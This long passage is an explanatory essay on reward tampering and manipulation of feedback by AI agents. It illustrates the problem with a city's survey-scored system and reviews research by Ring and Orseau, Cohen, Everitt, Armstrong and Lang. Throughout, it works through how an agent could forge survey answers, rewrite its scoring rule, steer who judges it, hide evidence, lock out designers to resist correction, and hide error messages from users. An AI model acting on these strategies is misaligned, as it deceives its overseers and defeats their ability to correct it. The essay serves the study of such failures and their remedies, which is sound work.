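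Unemployed people placed themselves about 0.8 of a rung below people in full-time work. For unemployment to lower the national average as much as the political questions did, three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs. Deaton also calculated that the recession should have lowered the average by 0.06, using a five-point rise in unemployment and a 5 percent fall in income, the largest changes consistent with the data. After he corrected for question order, the actual drop from January 2008 to December 2010 was 0.08.

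A few questions about politics therefore moved the average roughly ten times as far as the recession should have. This comparison somewhat understates what improving lives could do, because a recession spreads its harm unevenly, and a city that chose its projects well might raise the average more than undoing a recession would. But where 5 percent of people are out of work, ending unemployment would add only 0.04 to the average, even if unemployment caused the whole 0.8 gap. Deaton thinks the gap probably overstates the effect, because ill health and low spirits also make people less likely to have a job.

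Real question-order effects are much smaller than the four points in the invented case, so the threat of losing all reward deters more. Suppose the average is 6.4 with the political questions in place, 7.0 without them and 6.46 after a program that cancels a recession. If discovery brings a reward of 0, dropping the questions beats the program only when p is below about 0.08. But few cities would give a reward of 0 for a year's work because someone had reordered a questionnaire. If discovery merely restores the old questionnaire and the old score, dropping the questions wins whenever p is below 0.9.

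The sizes of these effects also influence what a learning system would discover first. With 1,000 respondents, chance variation in the average is about as large as the predicted effect of the recession. The number of respondents needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a system experimenting at random would need about a hundred times as many answers to notice that canceling a recession raises the score as to notice that politics lowers it.

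*Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's life evaluations only if they disapproved of that direction. A system that knew residents' opinions could drop the question only for those who disapproved. The political questions also affected some groups more than others and biased the results in favor of the elderly, so reordering a questionnaire can change who seems to need help.

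### The delusion box

In the city's case, the system compares a few projects. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what a far more capable agent would do if it could make its senses show anything. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if nothing limited its intelligence.

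Ring and Orseau place a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent sends the box a program along with its ordinary action, and the box applies that program to whatever the environment sends back. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau then compare four agents that maximize different things.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
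|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | the reward contained in its observations | shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, judged by its observations, the sooner the better | shows itself that it has reached the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | the number of possible environments it can rule out | avoids constant use, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

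The reinforcement learning agent does not need to be sure that the box exists before using it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r̄ the average reward it would earn without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 whenever the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that honest work earns the full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. With r̄ = 0.7, the equivalent of the city's 7, that threshold is about 0.77. The city's system needed only a 0.7 chance of success because its calculation kept the honest score at 7 in every case.

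The goal-seeking agent can choose the box much sooner, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If it could fake success in two steps but would need five to achieve it, a one-in-eight chance that the box exists is enough for it to choose the box.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, with proofs where they can give them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect a version that has to learn its environment to behave similarly. They consider the knowledge-seeking agent the only one of the four that behaves as designed. It would still not suit the city, because although it would want to see residents' true answers, it would have no reason to repair a leaking roof unless it would learn more by repairing the roof than by letting it leak.

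In the second half of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified version of this setting, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program. Once the box guarantees the full reward, the agent can lose reward only if something changes the agent itself. The city's system would be in a similar position after recording a 10 for everyone, because helping residents could not raise the score further but an audit could still lower it.

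### Tampering with data that the agent needs

The reinforcement learning agent can tamper with its reward and still see the world. Its observations consist of a reward and other information, and it can overwrite the reward while leaving the rest alone. Ring and Orseau contrast it with the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have to replace what they see and so lose their view of the world. When the same wellbeing reports supply both the reward and the information, the agent's need for accurate data restrains tampering, but only up to a point.

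Suppose the city's system can tamper only once, and only enough to raise this year's average to 7.5. Without tampering, it earns 7 this year and can use the accurate answers to choose next year's repairs, which earns it 8. If it tampers, it repairs the wrong flats next year and earns 6. Tampering earns 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 over the two years and not tampering earns 7 + 8 = 15, so the system leaves the answers alone.

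If the city gives the system a separate log of damp readings and rent arrears that guides repairs as well as the survey does, distorting the answers no longer harms next year's repairs. Tampering then brings 7.5 + 8 = 15.5, which is more than honesty brings. Even without the log, the system had only a weak reason not to tamper. If it could raise this year's answers to 10, tampering would bring 10 + 6 = 16 and beat honesty. If it could forge the answers every year, it would never need to know which flats were damp.

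The system might also create the separation itself by saving a copy of the original answers for its own planning before it alters the file that the scoring program reads. This works if the system forges answers, but not if it intimidates residents into giving false ones, because then there are no accurate answers to copy. A chatbot trained on follow-up surveys may not need a copy, since it can learn what it needs from the conversation without ever seeing the answers that set its reward.

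### Why an advanced agent would test the difference

The system in the four-project case prefers tampering because its objective is, by assumption, the reward it receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would also prefer tampering even if it had to work out what the reward was about.

The argument starts from how such an agent learns its goal. Designers send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that is. In the city, a high score follows a good year. The reward might depend on how residents' lives are going, or only on the number the program sends. As long as nobody interferes with the survey, both explanations predict the same scores.

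The next premise is that no observation can refute the hypothesis that reward depends on the number the program sends, because the reward the system receives is always that number. If the answers rise while lives stay the same, the system receives a higher reward, which counts against the alternative hypothesis that reward depends on lives. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate the message from what it refers to.

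Ambiguity alone does not make an agent tamper, because it might treat both explanations as possible and keep repairing flats, which earns a good score on either. A stronger objection is that trained systems don't care about reward in the first place. It came up in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, as the question of whether reward is really the "optimisation target". On this view, training uses reward to strengthen whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived. A system that has only earned reward by repairing flats may come to aim at repaired flats, and it may never try anything that would teach it a different aim. Whether this describes real systems is an empirical question.

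In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen argues that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival explanations of what brings reward, because otherwise they would fail at some tasks. Such an agent might find the intended explanation quite a bit more plausible and still test the other, if the test takes little effort and the agent has a long time to use the result.

In the city example, even a small probability that reward depends on the reported number can make it worthwhile to test altering the reports. Suppose the system has ten years left and alters the reports in one district out of a hundred. If its reward depends on lives, that district contributes 6 instead of 7, and the average falls by 0.01 for a year. If its reward depends on the reported number, the average rises by 0.03 that year, and the system can then alter reports everywhere and gain three points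 in each of the nine remaining years. Ignoring the risk of discovery, the trial is worthwhile if the system thinks the probability that its reward depends on the reported number is above roughly 1 in 2,700.

The premise that a test sacrifices little reward is easier to dispute. If the trial has a 1 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would make the system lose all 70 points it could have earned honestly over the ten years, the required probability rises to about 1 in 38. Cohen also makes an exception for settings such as chess, where he expects the intended explanation to be much simpler than the alternative. This exception probably doesn't cover the city's case, since "how well residents' lives are going" is hardly a simpler idea than "the number in the file".

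The agent must also be able to intervene in its feedback. In an essay about the paper, published by The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors use the example of an agent rewarded with a number that its camera sees. They argue that, under "a handful of plausible assumptions", any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its feedback has the same flaw. They also conclude that the agent would never stop trying to make sure the camera keeps seeing a 1, and that more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid or a meddling human damages the camera. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people without the energy to grow food.

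This conclusion requires an agent that prefers altered reports, has no other use for energy and sets no end to its planning. If the city's system raised its chance of keeping a score of 10 from 99 to 99.9 percent, it would gain 0.09 points a year, and each further improvement would bring less. The gains never reach zero, so such an agent would keep pursuing them. An agent with a ten-year contract, or one whose reward fell with every unit of energy it used, would eventually stop. Either agent would still have reason to tamper with the survey, because tampering would bring a net gain in reward within a single year.

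Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways of avoiding the problem and their biggest concerns about each. One is myopia, which means that the agent counts only near-term reward. If the city's system counted only the current year, it would run its trial only if it gave the number explanation a probability above 1 in 4, so myopia makes experiments much less attractive. It does not help once the system knows that altering reports raises its reward. Another is imitation learning, which gives up maximization and trains the system to act as human officials would. *Quantilization* is a compromise between maximization and imitation. The agent picks at random from the best-scoring part of the plans that people might plausibly choose. If officials would alter reports in one plan out of a thousand, an agent that picks from the top tenth would do so at most one time in a hundred. The agent would also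 pass over honest plans that no official would have thought of.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an earlier proposal, which confines the agent's interests to a room. The agent penalizes models of the world that need a lot of memory. A model in which the agent's actions change the outside world, and the outside world then changes the agent's reward within the same episode, should need more memory than one that covers only the room. With a large enough penalty, the agent should discard the models that include the outside world and have no reason to interfere there. The approach suits tasks whose results an operator inside the room can judge. Residents live outside the room, so an agent that expected no reward from changing the outside world would have no reason to repair their flats.

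## Agents that judge the future by today's scoring rule

The city's system gains from rewriting its scoring program only because it predicts that the new program will score its later work. Designers can remove that gain by making the system plan through what Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward-function optimization*. The system still predicts where each plan would lead, but it scores every predicted year with the scoring program in use when it plans.

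In the city, the system would first read today's scoring program. For each possible plan, it would predict the coming years, including the answers residents will record, then run today's program on those predicted answers and add up the scores. It would carry out the first year of the plan with the highest total, then repeat the process with whatever scoring program is in force by then.

Let S_t be the state of the world in year t, and Θ_t the scoring rule in force that year. A standard agent planning in year k maximizes the expected value of

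Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

summed over year k and all later years. The modified agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

Suppose residents' answers will average 6 next year, but next year's scoring program will return 10 whatever they answer. A standard agent counts that year as a 10. The modified agent counts it as a 6, because it applies today's program, which averages the answers. It can't gain by changing today's program either, because that program is already in place when it chooses.

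This requires *query access*, meaning the agent can run the scoring rule on situations that have not happened, just as the city can test its program on invented answers. Many agents instead learn a model that predicts reward from the rewards they have received. Everitt and colleagues warn in the 2019 version of their paper that such a model can come to predict high reward for tampering. If a fault once made the city's program return 10 for an average answer of 6, a model trained on that year's data may learn that a broken program brings a high score. An agent that planned with this model would again value rewriting the program at 10, even though it used only its current model.

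The idea goes back to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the utility function that defines its goal. It makes a change only after proving that the change would bring more utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search for a better change. The proof uses the current utility function, so the machine can adopt a new goal only if doing so is better by the old goal's standards. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly shows that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict increase in value.

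### Planning for a rule that may change

The city may still change the rule, and the system's aims will then change with it. In the grid game, the agent might carry rocks to the goal area, then remove them once its rule rewards only diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency*, or TI.

A *TI-considering* agent takes such changes into account. It plans backwards from the final year, working out what it would do under each rule that might then be in force and using the results to plan the year before. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if all its later actions will serve today's rule, though it follows a new rule once one takes effect.

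*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three closely related agents, called hedonistic, realistic and ignorant.

| Agent | Rule used to score future years | Rule it expects its later actions to serve | Effect on its motives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (hedonistic) | the rule in force each year | not essential to the result | seeks a rule that gives higher scores | tampers with the rule |
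| TI-considering (realistic) | today's rule | the rule in force each year | preserves today's rule | resists correction |
| TI-ignoring (ignorant) | today's rule | today's rule | indifferent to changes | damages its rule by accident |

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent sends the command, but a realistic agent does not, because its present utility function counts later games and it would have no reason to win them after the change. In the causal diagram, changing next year's rule affects the score only by changing what the agent does next year. A TI-considering agent's only motive for influencing the rule is therefore to keep it as it is.

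Suppose the city's system has been altering the reports, so that recorded answers average 10 while actual wellbeing averages 6. It has five years left. The designers discover the inflation and plan to subtract four points, starting in the second year, from every answer that an independent interviewer cannot confirm. From then on, altering the reports would earn 6 and improving lives would earn 7, so the system would improve lives.

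A TI-considering agent foresees this and judges it by the old rule, a plain average. It expects a total of 38 with the correction (one year at 10 and four at 7) and 50 without it. So it would give up to 12 points, more than it can earn in any one year, to stop the correction. It might hide the evidence of inflation or lock the designers out of the program.

A TI-ignoring agent expects 50 points either way, because it assumes that it will go on altering reports whatever the designers do. It would therefore not give up any points to stop them. Its forecast is wrong, but this error allows the designers to correct the system.

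The TI-considering agent resists only corrections that would change its behavior. If the designers took four points off every answer, altering the reports would score 6 and improving lives would score 3. The system would still alter the reports, so it would lose nothing by the old rule and have no reason to resist the change. A standard agent would resist this change because its scores would fall. But the corrections that the TI-considering agent doesn't resist are of little use to the city, because they leave the system's behavior unchanged.

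A motive to preserve the rule can also be useful. If a mayor facing an election tried to replace the program with one that gave better figures, a TI-considering system would have reason to prevent the change, while a TI-ignoring system would allow it. But the same motive could make a TI-considering system remove safeguards that lower its expected score. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that a realistic agent may stop itself from exploring unfamiliar actions or from learning more about what its goal should be.

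### Tolerating correction without helping it

The 2016 paper treats the ignorant agent's indifference as a defect, because an agent that ignores the effects of changing itself may change itself by accident. If the city's system could free some disk space by overwriting its scoring program, it would have no reason not to. The later work on reward tampering treats this indifference as an advantage, because the agent does not resist correction. Designers who choose a TI-ignoring agent must themselves protect the scoring program from accidental changes.

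Everitt and colleagues call an agent *weakly corrigible* if it has no incentive to prevent its users from updating its objective. A *strongly corrigible* agent also has reasons to keep updates possible and to avoid changes that users might later want to reverse. TI-ignoring agents can fail both of these added requirements. If the connection the designers use to install corrections broke down, the city's system would have no reason to repair it. The system might also sign a ten-year contract with a firm that sends residents flattering letters before each survey. The letters would then keep arriving even if the designers corrected the system in the second year.

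Designers may also build a TI-considering agent by accident. Everitt and colleagues suggest that whether this happens could depend on the learning algorithm. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so its estimates may include the effects of a changed rule. Q-learning instead uses the next action that the agent currently rates highest, so it may be naturally TI-ignoring.

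### Three assumptions about the rule

The argument that a TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence future rules depends on three assumptions. The rule must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It must be *uninformative*, meaning the agent can learn nothing useful about the world from a future rule. It must also be *state-based*, meaning today's rule scores the state of the world regardless of what the future rule will be.

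Privacy fails if the city publishes its scoring rule and residents answer differently because of it. Residents who read that answers below 4 count for nothing may write 4 instead of 3. The rule then influences the answers directly, and the system has a reason to choose a rule that leads people to give higher answers. If announcing a new rule raised the average answer from 6 to 7.5, even a TI-ignoring agent would prefer changing the rule over improving lives.

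Making the rule public can also give the agent a reason to resist correction again. Suppose residents who read about the discount for unconfirmed answers become wary of the system's letters, and altering the reports then raises the average only to 8. A TI-ignoring agent expects 10 in the first year and 8 in each of the next four, a total of 42 instead of 50. It would give up to 8 points to stop the announcement, but would have no reason to stop the same correction if the city kept it secret. A public body can hardly keep its rule secret for long. A company that trains a chatbot on follow-up surveys might find this easier, because users can know that their answers train the model without knowing how the company scores them.

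Everitt and colleagues point out that privacy also fails in games where players can read each other's code. An agent in such a game may need to change its reward function to get a good contract. The city's system could face a similar problem if a landlord read its scoring rule and worked out the most it would pay for a repair.

A rule can also contain information about residents' lives. Suppose the panel hears about contaminated water in two tower blocks and gives answers from those blocks extra weight. The system could learn from the new weights where to look for a problem, so a future rule could help it plan. This gives the system a reason to influence the rule, but only to make it more informative, as with the unscored log of complaints. The city could largely remove that reason by giving the panel's evidence to the system directly.

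A plain average is state-based because it depends only on the recorded answers. If the city tried to protect the program by adding a penalty for any change to it, the rule would no longer be state-based. Today's rule would then give a lower score to any future in which the program had changed, so even a TI-ignoring agent would have reason to resist the designers' corrections. The 2016 paper considers punishing self-modification in this way and concludes that it is unnecessary. It adds that some modifications are useful, such as ones that speed up the agent's calculations, and that a penalty exempting only the useful ones may be hard to write.

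### The reporting route stays open

If the assumptions hold, a TI-ignoring agent values the four projects as follows.

| Project | Mean report | Score from the rule then in force | Score from today's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve lives | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2. Alter the reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3. Rewrite the scoring rule | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 4. Win over those who train the rule | 6 | 10 | 6 |

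The agent no longer tries to rewrite the program or win over the panel, because both are now worth less than improving lives. But it still alters the reports, which remains worth three points more than improving lives, so the earlier calculations about the risk of discovery still apply. Agents that keep learning their rule from feedback need further analysis.

Current-reward-function optimization does not block the path A → Θ^O → O → R. Both today's program and tomorrow's would return 10 for a set of forged tens. The 2016 paper notes the same gap in its chess example. Its result keeps the agent from changing its utility function, but not from changing the chessboard program to report high reward for lost games.

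Schmidhuber's machine also has this gap when its utility is the sum of the rewards it receives from outside. He mentions environments where the best strategy is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, and this would be an improvement by its original utility function.

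### Why today's reporting process is harder to hold fixed

If judging the future by today's scoring rule removes the motive to change the rule, judging it by today's reporting process should remove the motive to change how people answer. The system would predict residents' future welfare, work out what they would answer if the city surveyed them exactly as it does now, and score those answers with today's program. In the notation of the diagram, it would maximize the sum of

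r(o(W_t, Θ^O_k), Θ^R_k).

The four projects would then be worth 7, 6, 6 and 6, and the system would improve lives.

Everitt and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2019 version of their paper and explain why they do not recommend it. The scoring rule usually runs on a nearby computer, so designers can give the agent a copy, but the relation between the world and the observations is usually very complex and outside the designers' control. In the city, the system would need a function that takes a description of a resident's life five years from now and returns the number she would write on today's questionnaire, and nobody has such a function.

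The system could try to estimate it from past surveys, but those surveys link answers to data such as income and rent arrears, never to welfare itself. If the system estimated that a new kitchen added two points when it really added half a point, it would buy too many kitchens. The designers would also have to tell the system how to separate changes in a resident's life from changes in how she answers, which is hard in cases such as therapy and lowered expectations. Freezing today's process would also preserve its faults, such as people's tendency to hide part of their unhappiness after a breakup. To address tampering with observations, Everitt and colleagues instead use belief-based reward, which the agent computes from its own estimate of the state of the world.

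But some parts of the reporting process are programs, and the city could treat them like the scoring rule. It could have the system predict what residents will write, then apply today's sampling and storage programs to those predictions before scoring them. Forging the stored answers would then be worth only 6, because the system's calculation would use today's storage program, without the forgery. Frightening residents into writing 10 would still be worth 10, because they would write that number themselves.

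## Agents that learn from people what counts as a good life

The city may not know which scoring rule it wants. A plain average of survey answers doesn't settle whether one miserable resident should count for more than five slightly bored ones, or how to weigh better health against livelier evenings. The city could ask people to judge each year's results and fit the rule to their judgements, instead of deciding these questions in advance. Researchers call this *reward modeling*, and the program that turns judgements into a scoring rule is a *reward model*.

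Reward modeling is *online* if the agent keeps acting while new judgements change its rule. The rule in year t is then

Θ^R_t = RM(D_1, …, D_t),

where RM is the reward model and D_1 to D_t are the judgements so far. People can correct the rule when they see the agent exploiting it. But if the agent can affect who gives judgements, what they look at or what they say, the causal diagram gains an arrow from A to D. This completes the path A → D → Θ^R → R, so the agent may have an incentive to influence the judgements.

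In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system that runs a city and submits approvals of its own actions. An audit of the approval forms might catch this, but it would be harder to catch a system that leaves the forms alone and consults people who are easy to please.

### A panel that always asks for entertainment

Everitt and colleagues work through a small case like this in which an agent gathers rocks or diamonds and can ask either an expert or a fool which one people want. Their numbers also work for the city example. Suppose residents want either better health or more entertainment, and the system initially treats both as equally likely. The residents actually want better health, and a careful panel has just told the system so.

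The system has two actions left. If it tries to improve health, it succeeds 25 percent of the time, and if it tries to provide entertainment, it always succeeds. It can also use an action to consult an easily pleased panel, which asks for entertainment whatever residents want. The reward is 1 if the system delivers what the latest panel asked for, and 0 otherwise.

If the system pursues health twice, it expects a reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it consults the easily pleased panel and then provides entertainment, a standard agent expects 0 + 1 = 1, because the consultation earns nothing but changes the rule to reward entertainment. It therefore prefers to change the rule, even though residents get nothing they wanted.

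More time makes this worse. With n actions, pursuing health is worth 0.25n and consulting the easily pleased panel first is worth n − 1. Over ten actions, those values are 2.5 and 9. The standard agent would then pursue health only if each attempt succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

Everitt and colleagues compare the standard agent with three others, which use different judgements to score the same plans.

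| Agent | What decides whether entertainment counts | Health twice | Easily pleased panel, then entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the latest answer when the reward arrives: "entertainment" | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| TI-ignoring | the answer in force when it plans: "health" | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Direct learning | what residents actually want, as far as it can infer: health | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
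| Counterfactual | what the panel would have said under a default plan: "health" | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by arranging a different answer, but if an official convened the easily pleased panel, the agent would switch to entertainment the next day. It also has no reason to use an action to find out what residents want, because it plans as though later judgements will not change its aims.

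### Inferring what residents want

A *direct-learning* agent treats the rule that residents intend, Θ*, as a hidden fact and their judgements as evidence about it. It starts with a probability for each possible rule and updates these by Bayes' theorem:

P(Θ* | D, S) ∝ P(D | Θ*, S) × P(Θ*).

The term P(D | Θ*, S) is the *likelihood*, the probability that people would give these judgements if they wanted Θ* and the world were in state S. The state includes who is answering and what the agent has done to them. In the example, the agent knows that the easily pleased panel says "entertainment" with probability 1 whether residents want entertainment or health. The panel's answer is therefore not evidence for either, so the agent remains certain that residents want health.

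The result depends on a correct likelihood. Suppose the designers tell the system that each panel independently names the right goal nine times in ten. After the careful panel says "health", the system gives health a probability of 0.9. If the other panel then says "entertainment", the two answers cancel and the probability falls to 0.5. An attempt at entertainment now has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for health, so the system provides entertainment.

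This mistaken agent would consult the second panel if it had five actions, but not if it had only two. With five actions, pursuing health throughout is worth 5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.125. If the agent asks first, it expects the panels to disagree with probability 0.18, which makes each later attempt worth 0.5, and to agree correctly on health with probability 0.81, which makes each attempt worth 0.25. Each of the four remaining attempts is worth 0.09 + 0.2025 = 0.2925 on average, so asking first is worth 1.17. Although the agent is honestly trying to learn what residents want, it still ends up giving them entertainment.

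The agent cannot correct its likelihood from experience, because it never observes what people really want or the rewards that would follow, so the designers have to supply it. Some researchers derive it from the assumption that people judge roughly rationally: the better an option serves their goals, the more likely they are to choose it. But Everitt and colleagues point out that judgements an agent has corrupted need not fit that assumption. The city would have to state how likely a panel is to praise a bad year after flattery, a free dinner or a six-hour meeting, and do the same for any method the system might invent later.

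The opposite error is also dangerous, because a system that wrongly believes a panel's answers carry no information will ignore a genuine correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its own learning process, so that it does not resist if designers replace a faulty likelihood.

This specification is difficult, but it gives designers an agent that values future feedback. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, it would repair a broken connection for corrections and hesitate over the ten-year contract for flattering letters. Both advantages require a correct likelihood. Seeking information can also lead to bad behavior, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates people about their preferences.

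### Asking what residents would have said

A *counterfactual* agent looks for the plan that scores best under the rule people would have taught it if it had followed a fixed default plan. To score a plan, it predicts the plan's outcomes and uses everything it has learned to work out what judgements people would have given under the default. It then passes those judgements to an ordinary reward model and applies the resulting rule to the predicted outcomes.

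The city's default might be to repeat last year's repairs and convene the careful panel. That panel would say "health", so the system gains nothing by consulting anyone else. The predicted answers come from a world in which the system did not interfere with the panel, so the reward model can use them without correction. Designers therefore do not have to specify how people answer after every kind of manipulation.

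*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses an envelope to illustrate when an agent can affect its own goal. If designers tell an agent to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing about that goal by doing so.

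The default plan has to be safe, meaning that it leads to judgements worth following. If the plan included a visit to the easily pleased panel, the rule would reward entertainment and the agent would provide it at once. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a default policy to reasonable but subhuman competence in a sealed simulation. Even inaction is a questionable default for a city, because people who have gone a year without heating may judge everything by whether it makes them warmer.

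The agent also needs a causal model good enough to predict answers that nobody gave. It can learn such a model only if people form their judgements the same way whether or not the agent has intervened. The 2019 paper mentions a simpler approach for question-answering systems, which is to decide at random whether anybody reads an answer. Similarly, the city could run the default plan in a few randomly chosen districts and fit the rule to the judgements made there. That would work only if the system's activities elsewhere did not influence people in those districts.

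A counterfactual agent may also ignore a correction that it should follow. Suppose the system's repairs uncover asbestos, and the panel responds by giving much more weight to health. Under the default plan, nobody would have opened the walls and the panel would not have changed its view, so the agent would keep using the old weights.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that separate learning from manipulation. They describe a learning process by the probability it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if this probability depends only on what the history reveals about the environment:

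P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible environments μ. Each environment fixes how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in. Direct learning and counterfactual learning both meet this condition.

A learning process has the weaker property of being *unriggable* if the agent's actions may affect which reward function it ends up with, but not the average reward function it expects beforehand. Any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, the reverse also holds as far as these averages are concerned.

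Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A child who should be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, and a child who should be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one.

| What the child believes about the parents | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, but on which career is unknown | uninfluenceable |
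| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact. If the child knows that they disagree, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. The case of independent parents falls in between. Each parent has even odds of saying banking, so the child cannot make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent still determines the answer.

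An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that color wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the other color's victory instead, and it does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because each color is equally likely to be the rewarded one with or without the swap.

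Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other, and the parents at different distances. The mother's answer counted as correct, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask. Its rule gave equal weight to both careers until it heard an answer, so it collected the money and valued the result at 4.9. By the correct rule it earned −0.1, while a counterfactual agent earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It valued its policy at 5.2 but earned only 2.45 by the correct rule. The counterfactual agent walked to the mother and earned 5.0.

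The city's system could avoid asking questions for the same reason. Suppose its rule gives half weight to health and half to entertainment until a panel meets, and the system can predict with certainty that the panel would say "health". Convening the panel and then making one attempt at health has an expected value of 0.25. Providing entertainment twice without asking is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The system would therefore not convene the panel, and there would be no corrupted judgement for anyone to find.

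Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide much in advance, including what counts as asking someone. This conflicts with the main attraction of online reward modeling, that people can correct the rule as they discover its faults.

### When giving feedback changes a life

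Direct learning also requires judgements to be private in the same sense as the scoring rule, meaning that they have no direct effect on the world. This assumption is reasonable for rocks and diamonds, because saying that one prefers diamonds does not change the stones. It is less reasonable for wellbeing, because a resident who spends an evening comparing two years of her life may feel differently about both afterwards.

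A panel meeting could change how a participant answers the next survey. A few questions about politics shifted the answers in Gallup's survey, and an evening of discussion might shift them more. Suppose a meeting about the city's recent improvements raises each participant's answer by two points without improving anyone's life. If the system can invite everybody, the average report rises from 6 to 8, which is higher than the 7 it would get by improving lives. A direct-learning agent that scores reports would therefore hold meetings for their effect on the survey, even if it already knew what every participant would say.

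The meeting could also make her life better. Lonely residents may enjoy the company and feel glad that somebody asked. This gives the system a reason to invite the people who will enjoy the evening most, and their judgements may not be typical. A direct-learning agent with an accurate likelihood could account for this, whereas an ordinary reward model would fit the rule to the judgements of whoever came.

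The hardest case is one in which the system changes what residents want. Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended task, Θ*, is fixed, so the agent cannot influence it. Suppose instead that the system can spend its first action on a workshop that really persuades residents to prefer entertainment to health. If the designers count what residents want at the end, the workshop followed by entertainment is worth 1, compared with 0.5 for pursuing health. The system then has the same preference as the standard agent, even though its belief about what residents want is perfectly accurate. If the designers count only the original wants, the workshop plan is worth 0, but the system will also ignore the new wants of anyone who changes her mind after honest reflection.

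A counterfactual agent would evaluate outcomes by the wants residents would have had under the default plan. It would therefore gain nothing from the workshop, but this does not settle whose judgement should count after successful therapy. A woman who has recovered from depression may reasonably reject what she would have said if she had stayed ill.

The city could avoid some of these effects by asking strangers from another town to judge its results, since the verdict would hardly affect their own lives. But they would have to rely on files and summaries, and the system might influence what those contained.

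### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare examples of a system's behavior, a reward model learns from their choices, and the system learns to score well on that model.

Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s. A person who sees only an observation o forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges the average value under that belief:

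G_obs = Σ B(s | o) × G(s).

Lang and colleagues assume that people comparing two sequences of behavior tend to choose the one that looks better, and do so more reliably when the apparent difference in value is larger. Standard RLHF treats these choices as though people had seen everything that happened. With enough comparisons, it therefore trains the system to maximize how good its behavior looks rather than how good it is. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. If the user is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, hiding the errors earns more reward than reporting them.

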